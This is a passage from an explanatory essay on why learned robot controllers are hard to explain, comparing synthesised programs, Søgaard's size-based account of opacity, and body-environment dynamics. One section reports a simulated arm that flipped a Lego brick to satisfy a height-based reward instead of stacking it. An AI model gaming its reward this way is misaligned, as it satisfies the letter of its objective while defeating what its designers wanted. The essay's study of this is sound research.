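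| Search without the added laps | – | – |
| Search without the sketch | – | – |

The network was faster on both training tracks, but it crashed on all four tracks that it had not trained on, while the programs completed them. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped better because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the weight on forward speed in the reward. Learning was unreliable, and only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Of those 13, 76% finished one unseen track and 69% finished the other. All four that completed Aalborg finished both of its unseen tracks. The reward thus explains much of the difference that Verma and colleagues found.

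### Tracing one decision

This is the acceleration policy that Verma and colleagues obtained for Aalborg, in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then target = 0.44
else target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target - RPM)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM - RPM)
```

RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. TrackPos is the car's position across the track, from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. The program does not use the other 27 sensors.

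Suppose TrackPos is 0.3 and the engine speed is 0.38. The condition is false, so the target is 0.40. The output depends on whether the engine speed was already 0.38 or has just risen from 0.37.

| Term | Steady at 0.38 | Just risen from 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Present gap | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Recent gaps | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Latest change | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| Acceleration | 0.08 | −0.41 |

When the engine speed is steady, the car accelerates gently. When the engine speed has just risen, the third term outweighs the others and the car eases off, even though the engine is still below its target speed. "The engine was below its target speed" would therefore be a poor explanation of why the car eased off.

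The condition is also very narrow. On a track ten metres wide, it holds only when the car is within 5 millimetres of the centre line. A reader can work this out from the first line, but an observer would be unlikely to discover it by watching the car. The program doesn't show why the search produced such a narrow band. To find out, an engineer would have to examine the network the program imitated and the laps in the stored set.

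### A program with a loop from one demonstration

Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *From explanation to synthesis*, started with less information. Their PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to inspect four coloured blocks and a rubber duck in a fixed order, reversing direction each time it reached the duck. They recorded one demonstration, without marking where one movement ended and the next began.

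They assumed that the demonstration was a series of simple controllers, each moving the joints towards a goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. At every moment, their algorithm holds a collection of guesses about the current goal and the constant of proportionality. It keeps some guesses with small changes and replaces others with new ones, then weights each according to how well it predicts the recorded speed. To see how many guesses fit, it computes

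N = 1 / Σ Lₖ²,

where Lₖ is the weight of guess k and all the weights add up to 1. With 50 equally good guesses, N is 50; if one guess has all the weight, N is 1. During a switch to a new goal, few of the existing guesses fit and N is low. When the goal is clear, usually about halfway through a movement, N reaches a peak, and the algorithm records the best guess.

The algorithm takes new guesses from positions the arm reaches later in the recording. It chooses among them using a neural network that predicts the robot's movements from camera images. It favours positions in the parts of the image that most affect the network's prediction, because those parts often contain the objects that matter. When Burke and colleagues left the network out, the algorithm failed to find sensible goals.

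The algorithm then groups similar goals, reducing the recording to a sequence that uses five distinct symbols, one for each object. It looks for repeated sequences, which it turns into loops, and for sequences that run forwards and then backwards. The resulting program makes the robot visit the blocks and the duck, go back through the blocks and return to the duck. The robot does this six times, then makes one last pass through the objects.

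The demonstration came from a hand-written program that repeated the task forever. One finite recording cannot show endless repetition, so the "6" reflects when the recording stopped. An operator who knows the task can notice this and change the number.

The program still needs to find the objects when somebody moves them, so Burke and colleagues trained further networks to locate each goal in a camera image. When the blocks were rearranged, the robot still visited them in the original order, which the network trained to predict its movements directly could not do. A reader can therefore see the order of visits in the program, but not how a network decides where "goal 3" is.

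The method assumed that important objects attract the robot, which isn't true of obstacles. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, corrected this by favouring possible goals close to the robot's actual path. From a demonstration on a simulated oil rig, their system recovered a similar program, including the loop and the reversal.

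These three methods are founding work. Language models now write such programs too. *Neurosymbolic Robot Programming* (Alt, 2025) describes, for example, language models generating Python code that calls a robot's functions for detecting and grasping objects.

### The case for self-explanatory programs

Advocates first point out that the terms in a program refer to things a person can check. An engineer can compare RPM with a measurement of the engine's speed and ask whether 0.40 is a sensible target. Burke and colleagues display the inferred goals on the camera image, so an operator can judge whether the arm should go there. The check is needed because a term's value comes from a sensor reading or a network's estimate, either of which can be wrong. If dirt on a sensor makes an obstacle seem close, the braking rule accurately explains why the robot stopped, even though there was no obstacle.

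The second argument is that one branch accounts for one action. When the soccer robot kicks, an investigator can find the condition that selected kicking and see which readings satisfied it. In a network, most of the units may have contributed to the action. A branch can still take some work to understand, as the racing program shows, and a long program has many branches. Verma and colleagues allowed at most five nested "if" statements and, when two programs' lap times were within a second of each other, preferred the one with fewer. Typical industrial programs have thousands of lines, according to *BANSAI* (Alt, Dvorak and colleagues, 2024). Lipton's objection to very long rule lists applies to programs of that length.

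Advocates also argue that people can repair a fault by editing a line. For example, an operator can make the PR2 inspect the objects ten times by changing one number. The soccer experiment partly supports this claim, since adjusting the thresholds recovered much of the performance lost on the real robots. But software made those adjustments, which could not add conditions that the program lacked, and the repaired attacker still did worse than it had in simulation.

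Finally, software can prove properties of a program for all inputs in a given range. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For the program above, the reasoning is short enough to do by hand. The third term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.293, and the first term by at most 3.97 × 0.006, or about 0.024. Switching branches moves the target by 0.04, which changes the output by 0.04 × (3.97 + 5 × 0.01), or about 0.161. The remaining effect is negligible, so the total is about 0.48.

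When the researchers published this work in 2018, they knew of no tool that could verify their network in a reasonable time. The network had three layers of 600 units, while one leading tool had been tried only on networks up to 300 units wide. The proof shows that the program's output changes smoothly under the stated condition. It doesn't show that the car stays on the track, because proving that would also require a model of the car and the road.

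None of the three founding papers tested whether people understood the programs. Verma and colleagues say that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability, and they treat their policies as readable by construction. Later researchers ran user studies.

### Pairing a program with a differentiable model

Most industrial robots still run conventional programs. Alt and colleagues, several of whom work for the robot-software company ArtiMinds, say this is partly because engineers have to edit a robot's program for years and, in many factories, somebody has to certify that it is safe. But conventional programs are slow to tune. For example, a robot mounting a component on a circuit board may press the pins against the board and move in a spiral until they drop into the holes. The best size, spacing and speed for the spiral depend on the surface and on how far the holes tend to be from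 their expected positions.

Alt, Katic and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Program Parameter Inference via Differentiable Shadow Program Inversion*, keep the conventional program and build a second model, called a shadow program, that predicts what the robot will do when the original program runs. Every skill in the original has a counterpart in the shadow program with the same parameters. For a spiral search, a simple planner first computes the path the robot would follow if it touched nothing. A neural network then predicts how contact will alter the path, what forces will arise and whether the search will succeed. The network learns from recordings of the original program running with different settings.

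The shadow program is differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect the predicted result. It can then improve the parameters x in repeated steps,

x ← x − γ ∂Φ/∂x,

where Φ is a cost, such as the predicted time, and γ sets the size of the step. Engineers then transfer the new values to the original program, which could not be tuned this way directly because its skills are not differentiable.

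Alt calls the pair a Neurosymbolic Robot Program. The symbolic program runs the robot and is the version people read, edit and certify. The differentiable model learns from data and is used to find better settings, but it never controls the robot.

In one experiment, Alt trained a shadow program on 50,000 simulated spiral searches and 2,500 real ones. Compared with settings chosen by a human expert, tuning for success reduced failures by 79%, and tuning for speed reduced the average time by 31%. But tuning only for speed made failures about four times as common, because the shorter spirals often missed the hole.

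An engineer reading the tuned program would see how large the new spiral is but not why, because its size depends on the chosen objective and the shadow's predictions. Alt accepts this limit but argues that in many applications being able to explain the robot's behaviour is enough, even if the process that produced the program is opaque. That may satisfy an operator, but an accident investigator would also want to know who chose to minimise time.

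The BANSAI proposal extends this pairing to a robot's whole working life. Symbolic reasoning over a database of task knowledge produces the first version of the program, which engineers can then edit. During installation and production, the differentiable model keeps learning and suggests new settings as parts wear or products change. Alt and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests still apply, because the robot runs only the symbolic program. If the safety certificate covers a range of speeds and forces, tuning within that range doesn't require a new one. When they published the proposal, they had tested its components on real tasks but had not yet evaluated the whole system.

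Keeping the symbolic program in control limits what the robot can do, because the differentiable model can only change the settings of skills that the programming language already provides.

### Concepts supplied in advance

Sceptics can object that a synthesised program is readable only because its designer supplied the concepts. Verma and colleagues built PID controllers into the sketch, so the racing program predictably contains a target for a sensor reading. They write that the language and the sketch express what they consider interpretable. On this view, the search only fills in a structure the designer chose, and the explanation people read in the result is largely the designer's own.

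Advocates can accept most of this description and reply that the method is meant to work this way. Alt describes programming as communication in both directions. People use the program to instruct the robot, and they also learn from it what the robot is doing. This works only if the writers and readers of the symbols agree on what they mean, so somebody has to define the terms in advance. If the search invented its own terms, people would have to work out their meanings afterwards, as they do with a network.

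The search, rather than the designer, selected two of the car's 29 sensors and found the numbers for combining them. Engineers can examine and dispute these choices because they already understand the terms. Without the sketch, which encodes the designer's knowledge, the search found no program that could complete a race.

The reply is less convincing when the language lacks a concept that the task needs. Burke and colleagues also applied their method to a robot that moved blocks from one tower to another. Their language had no term for placing a block on top of a tower, so each height counted as a different goal. The resulting program was a plain sequence of 15 distinct controllers. A reader could inspect every step, but the program did not express the idea of stacking that connected them.

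A missing concept can also make a program misleading. Suppose the braking robot works on both wet and dry floors, but its programming language has terms only for distance and speed. The search might produce a cautious rule that keeps the robot safe on both. The rule would accurately explain why the robot brakes, but a reader who used it to judge how much room the robot needs on a dry floor would overestimate the distance.

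Designers can add a term for wet floors once they know that wet floors matter and have a sensor that detects them. Supplying terms is harder when the input is a camera image. All the inputs in the racing experiment were numbers that already had names, and Verma and colleagues left images to future work. Burke and colleagues used images but relied on neural networks to connect the program's symbols to objects in the scene.

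## The view that size and training history make it opaque

Another account blames the opacity of learned control on the number of parameters and the way training sets them, rather than on missing meanings. Even if researchers correctly labelled every quantity inside π0.5, nobody could keep billions of labels in mind. Søgaard (2024) argues for this account in detail in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. He discusses neural networks in general, but today's robot policies have all the properties he considers.

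### Two kinds of opacity and a test

Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot explain how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. This is loosely related to Boge's distinction between what a network has learned and how it learned it. Similarly, a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms. When the braking network stops on a clear road, "it was going faster than 9 m/s" is the first kind of explanation, and "the training examples stopped at 9 m/s" would be the second.

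Researchers have attributed the opacity of networks to five properties. Removing one of them from a network is a poor way to find out which is responsible, because the others may keep the network opaque. Søgaard compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences won't make the book easy to read, because the subject is still hard.

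He therefore works in the other direction. He takes a model that experts can already follow, adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is sufficient for opacity. His starting points are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and combines them all into a probability. People can work through both by hand. These are his verdicts:

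| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | calculates with continuous values | no | no |
| Non-linearity | does more than weight and add its inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | has parameters without a defined meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | learns from small batches of data in sequence | no | yes, unless the order makes no difference |

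Søgaard argues that size can make even a naive Bayes classifier opaque, because an explanation has to cover all the evidence that mattered. This holds even though each input contributes independently and a patient reader could go through a million parameters one at a time. A classifier might rate a 50-word film review as positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. For a 100-word review it might be eight against four, and as reviews get longer, the list becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. Some large models have short explanations because only a few inputs matter, but many tasks don't allow this. It is still easy to explain where each naive Bayes parameter came from, however large the model is. One parameter might be the share of positive reviews that contain the word "good", which anyone can count.

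Continuous numbers are probably not enough to make a policy hard to follow. People can follow naive Bayes even though it calculates with continuous probabilities, and a decision tree with continuous inputs, such as height and age, can be perfectly clear. These examples don't help anyone divide a robot's movement into "reach" and "grasp", however.

The verdict on instrumentality contradicts the representation account. Søgaard compares a network's internal units to compound quantities such as mass, the product of volume and density, and points out that a small decision tree stays readable if one of its conditions uses mass. But mass already has a name, so adding it to a tree hardly tests what happens when a quantity has no stated meaning. His other example, clustering algorithms, is more relevant. They sort data into groups that need not match any category people already use, yet researchers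 traditionally regard them as transparent.

To show that training history does not affect inference-opacity, he imagines two identical networks. One was trained, and the other got the same parameters by chance when a computer filled it with random numbers, which is extremely unlikely but possible. Since the networks are identical, their outputs must be equally hard to explain.

### Following a non-linear network by hand

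Many writers attribute the opacity of networks to non-linearity, the step that stops a network from being one big weighted sum. The philosopher John Zerilli holds that a linear model remains intelligible piece by piece even when it is too large to take in at once, and that networks lack this advantage. Søgaard offers a counterexample, a rule that outputs "confident" when a small naive Bayes model gives a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is non-linear but easy to understand. He adds that programmers can generally translate a network into a decision tree, so if all networks were unintelligible, trees would be too.

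He also works through a chain of two non-linear steps:

- If x > 30, then f = 3x + 4. Otherwise f = x.
- If f > 15, then g = 4f + 3. Otherwise g = x.

When x is 15 or less, f equals x and does not exceed 15, so g = x. When x is between 15 and 30, f still equals x but exceeds 15, so g = 4x + 3. When x is above 30, f = 3x + 4, which is above 94, so g = 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19.

| x | f | g | Formula that applies |
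|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | x |
| 20 | 20 | 83 | 4x + 3 |
| 40 | 124 | 499 | 12x + 19 |

Two steps with two options each could give four combinations, but one never occurs because any x above 30 also makes f exceed 15. Søgaard admits that longer chains are harder to trace, though no harder than decision trees of similar complexity. If a reader can't follow a long chain, Søgaard attributes this to its length, which he counts as size.

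The chain also shows why counting parameters can be misleading. Each extra step adds only a few parameters but can double the possible combinations, so ten steps allow up to 1,024 and twenty allow up to just over a million. Søgaard acknowledges in a footnote that depth adds complexity and that one design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. He still maintains that opacity comes from size, whatever the design.

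### Are small networks always transparent?

Søgaard found no model in the literature that was both small and inference-opaque, and he proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exist. The two-unit braking network fits this hypothesis, since a page of algebra is enough to explain when the robot brakes. Researchers have also studied evolved robot controllers with only a few neurons, although these are hard to separate from the bodies they control.

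*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a harder test of the hypothesis. In one family, the network reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and must report the position of the second largest. The smallest network the researchers describe has 10 parameters and handles sequences of two numbers. They explained it by checking every region of inputs in which its output follows a single linear formula, and calculated that it should get about one input in 13,000 wrong, very close to the rate they measured. They also believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters.

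ARC put substantial effort into explaining a third network, with 432 parameters, and did not succeed. The network has 16 internal units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other eleven have denser connections. The descriptions of the five are approximations, and their errors matter more in the more complex units. Checking every region is no longer feasible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. The network uses its 16 units again for each of the ten numbers, so it makes 160 choices between zero and a positive value, even though it has only 432 parameters.

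This does not quite refute Søgaard, because ARC's standard is stricter than his. Its researchers want to use the network's structure to estimate how often it is right, at least as accurately as they could by running it on random sequences with the same amount of computation. An expert might be able to say why the network generally picks a certain position but not calculate its error rate. Still, the network's 432 parameters fit on a single page, and specialists who studied them closely could explain only part of the network. If "small" only means "small enough to follow", 432 parameters may not be small, but the hypothesis is then true by definition and implies nothing about robots.

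### Large programs and small networks

If Søgaard is right, a synthesised program is clear because it is small. A small enough network should be just as clear, and a large enough program should be as inference-opaque as a large network.

Earlier comparisons of networks and symbolic programs cannot show whether size is what makes networks opaque, because the programs differed from the networks in both form and size. Verma and colleagues' acceleration program for the Aalborg track contains seven numerical constants. If each unit in the network it imitated feeds every unit in the next layer, there are 720,000 connections between the three 600-unit layers alone. The program is far easier to read, but almost anything 100,000 times smaller than the network would be. A fair test would need either a program with hundreds of thousands of constants or a trained network with about seven.

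Lipton similarly objects to very long rule lists and very deep decision trees, which may be harder to follow than a compact network. He suggests that researchers could disagree about how long it is reasonable to spend working through a model, but only by a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is so limited. On that basis, π0.5 is too large to work through in any amount of time they might consider reasonable.

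But Lipton also separates a model's total size from the amount of calculation needed for one output, and trees and networks differ in the second. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, yet each decision takes only 20 answers. If such a tree controlled a robot that broke a plate, an investigator could print the 20 conditions that led to the action. In a typical dense network with a million parameters, most parameters would play some part in the output.

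Søgaard's definition concerns why a model behaves as it does in general, so the tree and the network both count as opaque. That is the right standard for an engineer who has to approve the robot for use. A user who asks "why did you just do that?" needs only one path through the tree. To that user, a large symbolic policy can be much less opaque than a network of the same size, although a path with 20 conditions may still be a poor explanation if nobody can see what the conditions have in common.

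### Properties acting together

Søgaard's test adds one property at a time, and he considers the objection that networks are opaque because they have all five at once. He replies that some networks don't have all five, since many have no non-linear steps and others use parameters with only two possible values. All the networks that matter here are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are other learning methods. He lists five, including online random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and update them as data arrive. He argues that a small online random forest is clearly inference-transparent, so instrumentality and incrementality together do not cause inference-opacity. He also replies that nobody has shown him a small, opaque model.

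He accepts that he has not proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity, which would require ruling out every other possible source. His replies also leave open whether some properties make the effect of size worse. A network with 10,000 parameters could be much harder to follow than a program with 10,000 constants, even if both are harder to follow than smaller versions of themselves. A test that only classifies systems as opaque or transparent would miss this difference.

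A likely candidate for such a property is how densely the parts of a policy affect one another. Søgaard mentions that interdependencies in dense networks add to their complexity, but he does not include density among his five suspected causes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose training forces most connections to zero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do a given task. At the same level of performance, these parts were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks than in ordinary ones. Increasing the total number of parameters while keeping the connections sparse improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, which is hard to explain if opacity depends on parameter count alone.

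These results are better evidence about the size of the parts than about whether the parts explain the network. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller parts but presented evidence that they do not match the computations the full model performs. Neither project involved robots.

Programmers have long kept large programs manageable by dividing the code into functions that affect each other only through a few stated inputs and outputs. This practice fits a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which Greif quotes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Humphreys calls a process transparent if someone can divide it into modular steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. An engineer can check once that a function for measuring the distance to an obstacle works, then read the rest of the program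 without keeping that function's code in mind.

Modularity therefore weakens the prediction that a large program must be as opaque as a network of equal size. Holtz and colleagues' soccer program has a separate condition for each change of skill, so a reader can study the move from intercepting to kicking on its own. But a synthesiser does not always produce modular code. The block-stacking program of Burke and colleagues was a plain list of 15 controllers, which would become very long for a task with a thousand blocks. Humphreys's requirement that the steps also work in combination is difficult for robots too, because two functions that never exchange data can still interfere if one moves the camera that the other relies on.

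### What training leaves behind

Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order of its training data, because hundreds or millions of examples may have affected each parameter and their order may have influenced the result. One of his examples is the perceptron, a single-layer network.

Suppose a perceptron makes a robot brake whenever ad + bv is above zero, where d is the distance to an obstacle, v is the speed, and a and b are the two parameters, both zero at the start. Training changes them only after a mistake. If the robot should have braked, the training algorithm adds d to a and v to b. If it should have driven on, the algorithm subtracts them. There are three training cases:

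- P: 1 metre away at 3 m/s, brake
- Q: 3 metres away at 5 m/s, brake
- R: 6 metres away at 3 m/s, drive on

The table shows a and b after each mistake, for two orders of the same cases.

| Step | Order P, Q, R | Order Q, P, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P wrong: 1, 3 | Q wrong: 3, 5 |
| 2 | Q right | P right |
| 3 | R wrong: −5, 0 | R wrong: −3, 2 |
| 4 | P wrong: −4, 3 | Q right |
| 5 | Q right | P right |
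| 6 | R right | R right |
| Final rule | brake if d < 0.75v | brake if d < 0.67v |

Both perceptrons now handle all three cases correctly, but they disagree elsewhere. At 10 m/s with an obstacle 7 metres away, the first brakes and the second drives on. Anyone can read either rule, so neither perceptron is inference-opaque. But someone with only the three cases and the final parameters cannot explain why the number is 0.75 and not 0.67 without trying possible orders of the cases, which is impractical with millions of examples.

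A synthesiser that tries programs in a fixed order does not have this problem. It returns the first program that fits all the cases, so shuffling the cases cannot change the result. It can also keep a record of the search. In the earlier braking example, the record would show which case ruled out "brake if d < 4.5" and which counterexample ruled out "brake if d < 0.9v". Together with the specification and the grammar, these entries explain why the search returned neither rule.

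Not every synthesiser has this advantage. If several thresholds fit, the result may depend on which one the constraint solver returns. Burke and colleagues' method relies on random guesses, so a full explanation of its result would have to include them. Verma and colleagues' search imitates a trained network, so the racing program's history includes that network's history. Something similar is true of code written by a language model. A program can therefore be readable and still be training-opaque. Similarly, some algorithms that update a decision tree one example at a time produce different trees when the same examples arrive in a different order, while ID5R guarantees the same tree for any order.

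In large networks, the random starting values matter as well as the order. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Small changes to the starting values or training settings led to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data, and some networks learned several at once. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 networks learned to classify sequences by whether they contained an odd or even number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units found to carry the answer well enough to pass a set threshold had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An engineer therefore cannot safely infer a policy's mechanism from its task and success rate.

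Developers can make the training history available by recording the order of the data and the random numbers, but it is far too long to read. For a network with n parameters that trains on m batches of data, Søgaard estimates that a summary would have to cover at least m × n² interactions, which is 10¹⁸ for a million parameters and a million batches. Predicting the final parameters from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset would shorten the task, but it skips the individual steps of training. Søgaard says that methods that trace an output back to influential training examples are also unreliable, because two networks with different starting values respond to different examples even if they train on the same data in the same order.

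### A reward satisfied by the wrong movement

Sometimes the specification is enough to explain a strange policy. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. To encourage lifting, they tried a reward based on the height of the brick's bottom face, but the arm learned to turn the brick upside down instead.

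If both bricks are the same height, the bottom face ends up about as high after a flip as after correct stacking. An engineer can work this out from the reward's definition, without looking at the network or its training history. The reward does not explain why training led to flipping rather than lifting. Flipping may be easier to discover by chance, but confirming this would require a record of the arm's attempts.

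Program synthesis could have led to the same mistake, since a search given the same reward and a language with a command for turning the wrist could also find a program that flips the brick. But an engineer could notice the unexpected command before running the program on a real robot. With a network, the engineer would probably have to watch the arm move to discover the problem.

### The opacity of people

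Søgaard finally asks what we are comparing networks to when we call them opaque. The alternative is often a person, and people are hard to explain too. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, Søgaard suspects that the eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not be able to confirm or deny this, because people's reports about their own reasoning are unreliable. She may also have forgotten the earlier patients, and nobody recorded the order in which she saw them.

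By contrast, anyone with access to a network can print out all its calculations, and developers can save its training history. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) go further and reject the description of networks as black boxes, because people designed and built them and know their mechanism. People do know the arithmetic in π0.5, but knowing how every layer combines its inputs doesn't explain why the plate broke.

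People can also be useful without being transparent. Lipton notes that human explanations may convey useful information even though they probably don't describe how the brain works. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that scientists can take responsibility for the workings of AI systems that are opaque to them, stressing the similarities between human and AI opacity.

The comparison matters most when a robot replaces a human driver or machine operator. It matters less when engineers are choosing between a network and a synthesised program, because a person's opacity does not make the network easier to certify. But a network has the practical advantage that engineers can rerun it, whereas nobody can return Mary to her earlier state and show her the same patient with thinner eyebrows. Engineers can run π0.5 again with the same camera images and initial random numbers, change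 one detail and compare the movements it produces. This repeats the network's calculation, but it may not reproduce physical events such as the way the plate slipped in the gripper.

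## The view that behaviour arises from body and surroundings as well as program

In the accounts based on representation and on size, the policy itself is the source of opacity. Researchers who study simple robots and simulated animals argue that no one can explain what a robot does just by reading its control program, whether that is a network or a page of code, because the behaviour also depends on the robot's body and surroundings. Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, concludes that researchers should study brain, body and environment as one system.

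### A vehicle with two sensors and two motors

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the Italian cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines. One of the simplest has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Suppose its whole program is

```
left motor speed  = 0.05 × left sensor reading
right motor speed = 0.05 × right sensor reading
```

with speeds in metres per second. A lamp ahead and to the left gives readings of 6 on the left and 4 on the right, so the left wheel runs at 0.3 m/s and the right wheel at 0.2 m/s. The vehicle turns at a rate equal to the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. If they are 0.2 metres apart, the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) a second.

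The program stays the same in every row of this table:

| Situation | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m/s | turns away from the lamp, 29° a second |
| Motor plugs swapped | 0.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s | turns towards the lamp, 29° a second |
| Wheels 0.4 metres apart | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 m/s | turns away from the lamp, 14° a second |
| Lamp straight ahead, both readings 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | drives straight at the lamp |

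With the plugs swapped, the vehicle also speeds up as it approaches, because the light gets brighter, and hits the lamp at full speed. An onlooker might call the first vehicle timid and the second aggressive. In the lecture slides *Braitenberg vehicles*, Schöner describes such functions as emerging from the nervous system, sensors, motors and body in a structured environment.

Braitenberg proposed a law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of these machines, explains that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's remark that people who guess tend to overestimate how complex the mechanism is.

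The law applies to an observer who sees only the behaviour. An engineer who has the two lines of code, the wiring diagram and the position of the lamp can predict every row of the table. The program alone therefore does not explain the vehicle's behaviour, but a full explanation need not be difficult.

### A pair of coupled equations

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats a robot and its surroundings as two dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose present state, together with any outside influences, determines how it changes next. In simplified form, the two systems are

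dc/dt = f(c, s(w))

dw/dt = g(w, m(c))

where c is the state of the controller and w is the state of the body and surroundings. The sensors give the controller s(w), and the motors act on the world through m(c). Somebody who reads the program learns f. Predicting the robot's path also requires s, m and g.

A small example shows how the two equations can produce something that neither describes. Suppose a robot has to turn towards a lamp, and x is the angle between its heading and the lamp. The controller's output u follows x with a lag τ, and the body turns at k degrees a second for each degree of u:

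τ du/dt = x − u

dx/dt = −ku

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

τ d²x/dt² + dx/dt + kx = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. Its solution swings past zero whenever 4kτ is greater than 1. Take a controller with a lag of 0.5 seconds. In a sluggish body with k = 0.4, 4kτ is 0.8 and the robot turns smoothly to face the lamp. In a nimble body with k = 2, 4kτ is 4. If that robot starts at rest, facing 10 degrees to one side of the lamp, it swings about 1.6 degrees past before turning back. An engineer who asks why it overshoots will not find the answer in the controller alone, because the same controller does not overshoot in the other body.

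### A governor that computes nothing

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that minds might work like James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed constant, rather than like digital computers. *What else could it be?* (2010) recounts how he compared Watt's device with a computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and start again. Watt's governor controls the valve without these steps. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

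The arms obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where θ is their angle from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n a gearing constant, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their swinging. This equation takes the engine's speed as given. A second equation has to describe how that speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ.

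Van Gelder denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, because each continuously affects the other and the relation is subtler than one thing standing for another. Tonneau reports that the philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. The equation partly supports both views. When the arms hold a steady angle away from the vertical, cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so the speed can be calculated from the angle. Just after a sudden change of load, the arms have not yet caught up, and the same calculation gives the wrong speed. The description "the angle measures the speed" therefore holds under some conditions, much like "it applies Ohm's law" for Smolensky's circuit network.

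The governor is nevertheless easy to explain, so continuous coupling alone does not make a machine opaque. It does not distinguish networks from programs either, because a running program also has a state that determines what it does next. Beer accepts in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that calling something a dynamical system does not by itself provide a scientific theory of it. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a notebook by a specialist in nonlinear dynamics, expresses doubt about the claim that dynamical accounts of thinking are incompatible with symbol processing.

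### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a much harder case in detail. A simulated agent slides left and right along the floor while one object at a time falls towards it. It should end up underneath circles and well away from diamonds. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42. Seven rays spread over 30 degrees measure the distance to the object.

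The controller has 14 neurons: seven for the rays, five interneurons that all connect to one another, and two for the motors. Each neuron's state s follows

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted sum of the outputs of connected neurons) + (sensor input),

so it approaches its new value gradually, as u did in the lamp example. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the network's numbers and favours versions that score well. The score depended only on how far the agent ended up from the object. The best agent averaged 99.83% over the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08% over 10,000 random ones. It first centres itself under any object, then moves back and forth beneath it, and finally stops or moves away.

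Beer began by experimenting on the agent's behaviour. He removed some of the diamond's corners and found that a single corner on either side was enough to make the agent move away, while the corner pointing down made almost no difference. The agent responded mainly to width, with a boundary at about 33 units. When he swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall, the effect varied irregularly with the timing of the swap, and the agent did not settle on a response until it had almost completed the movement.

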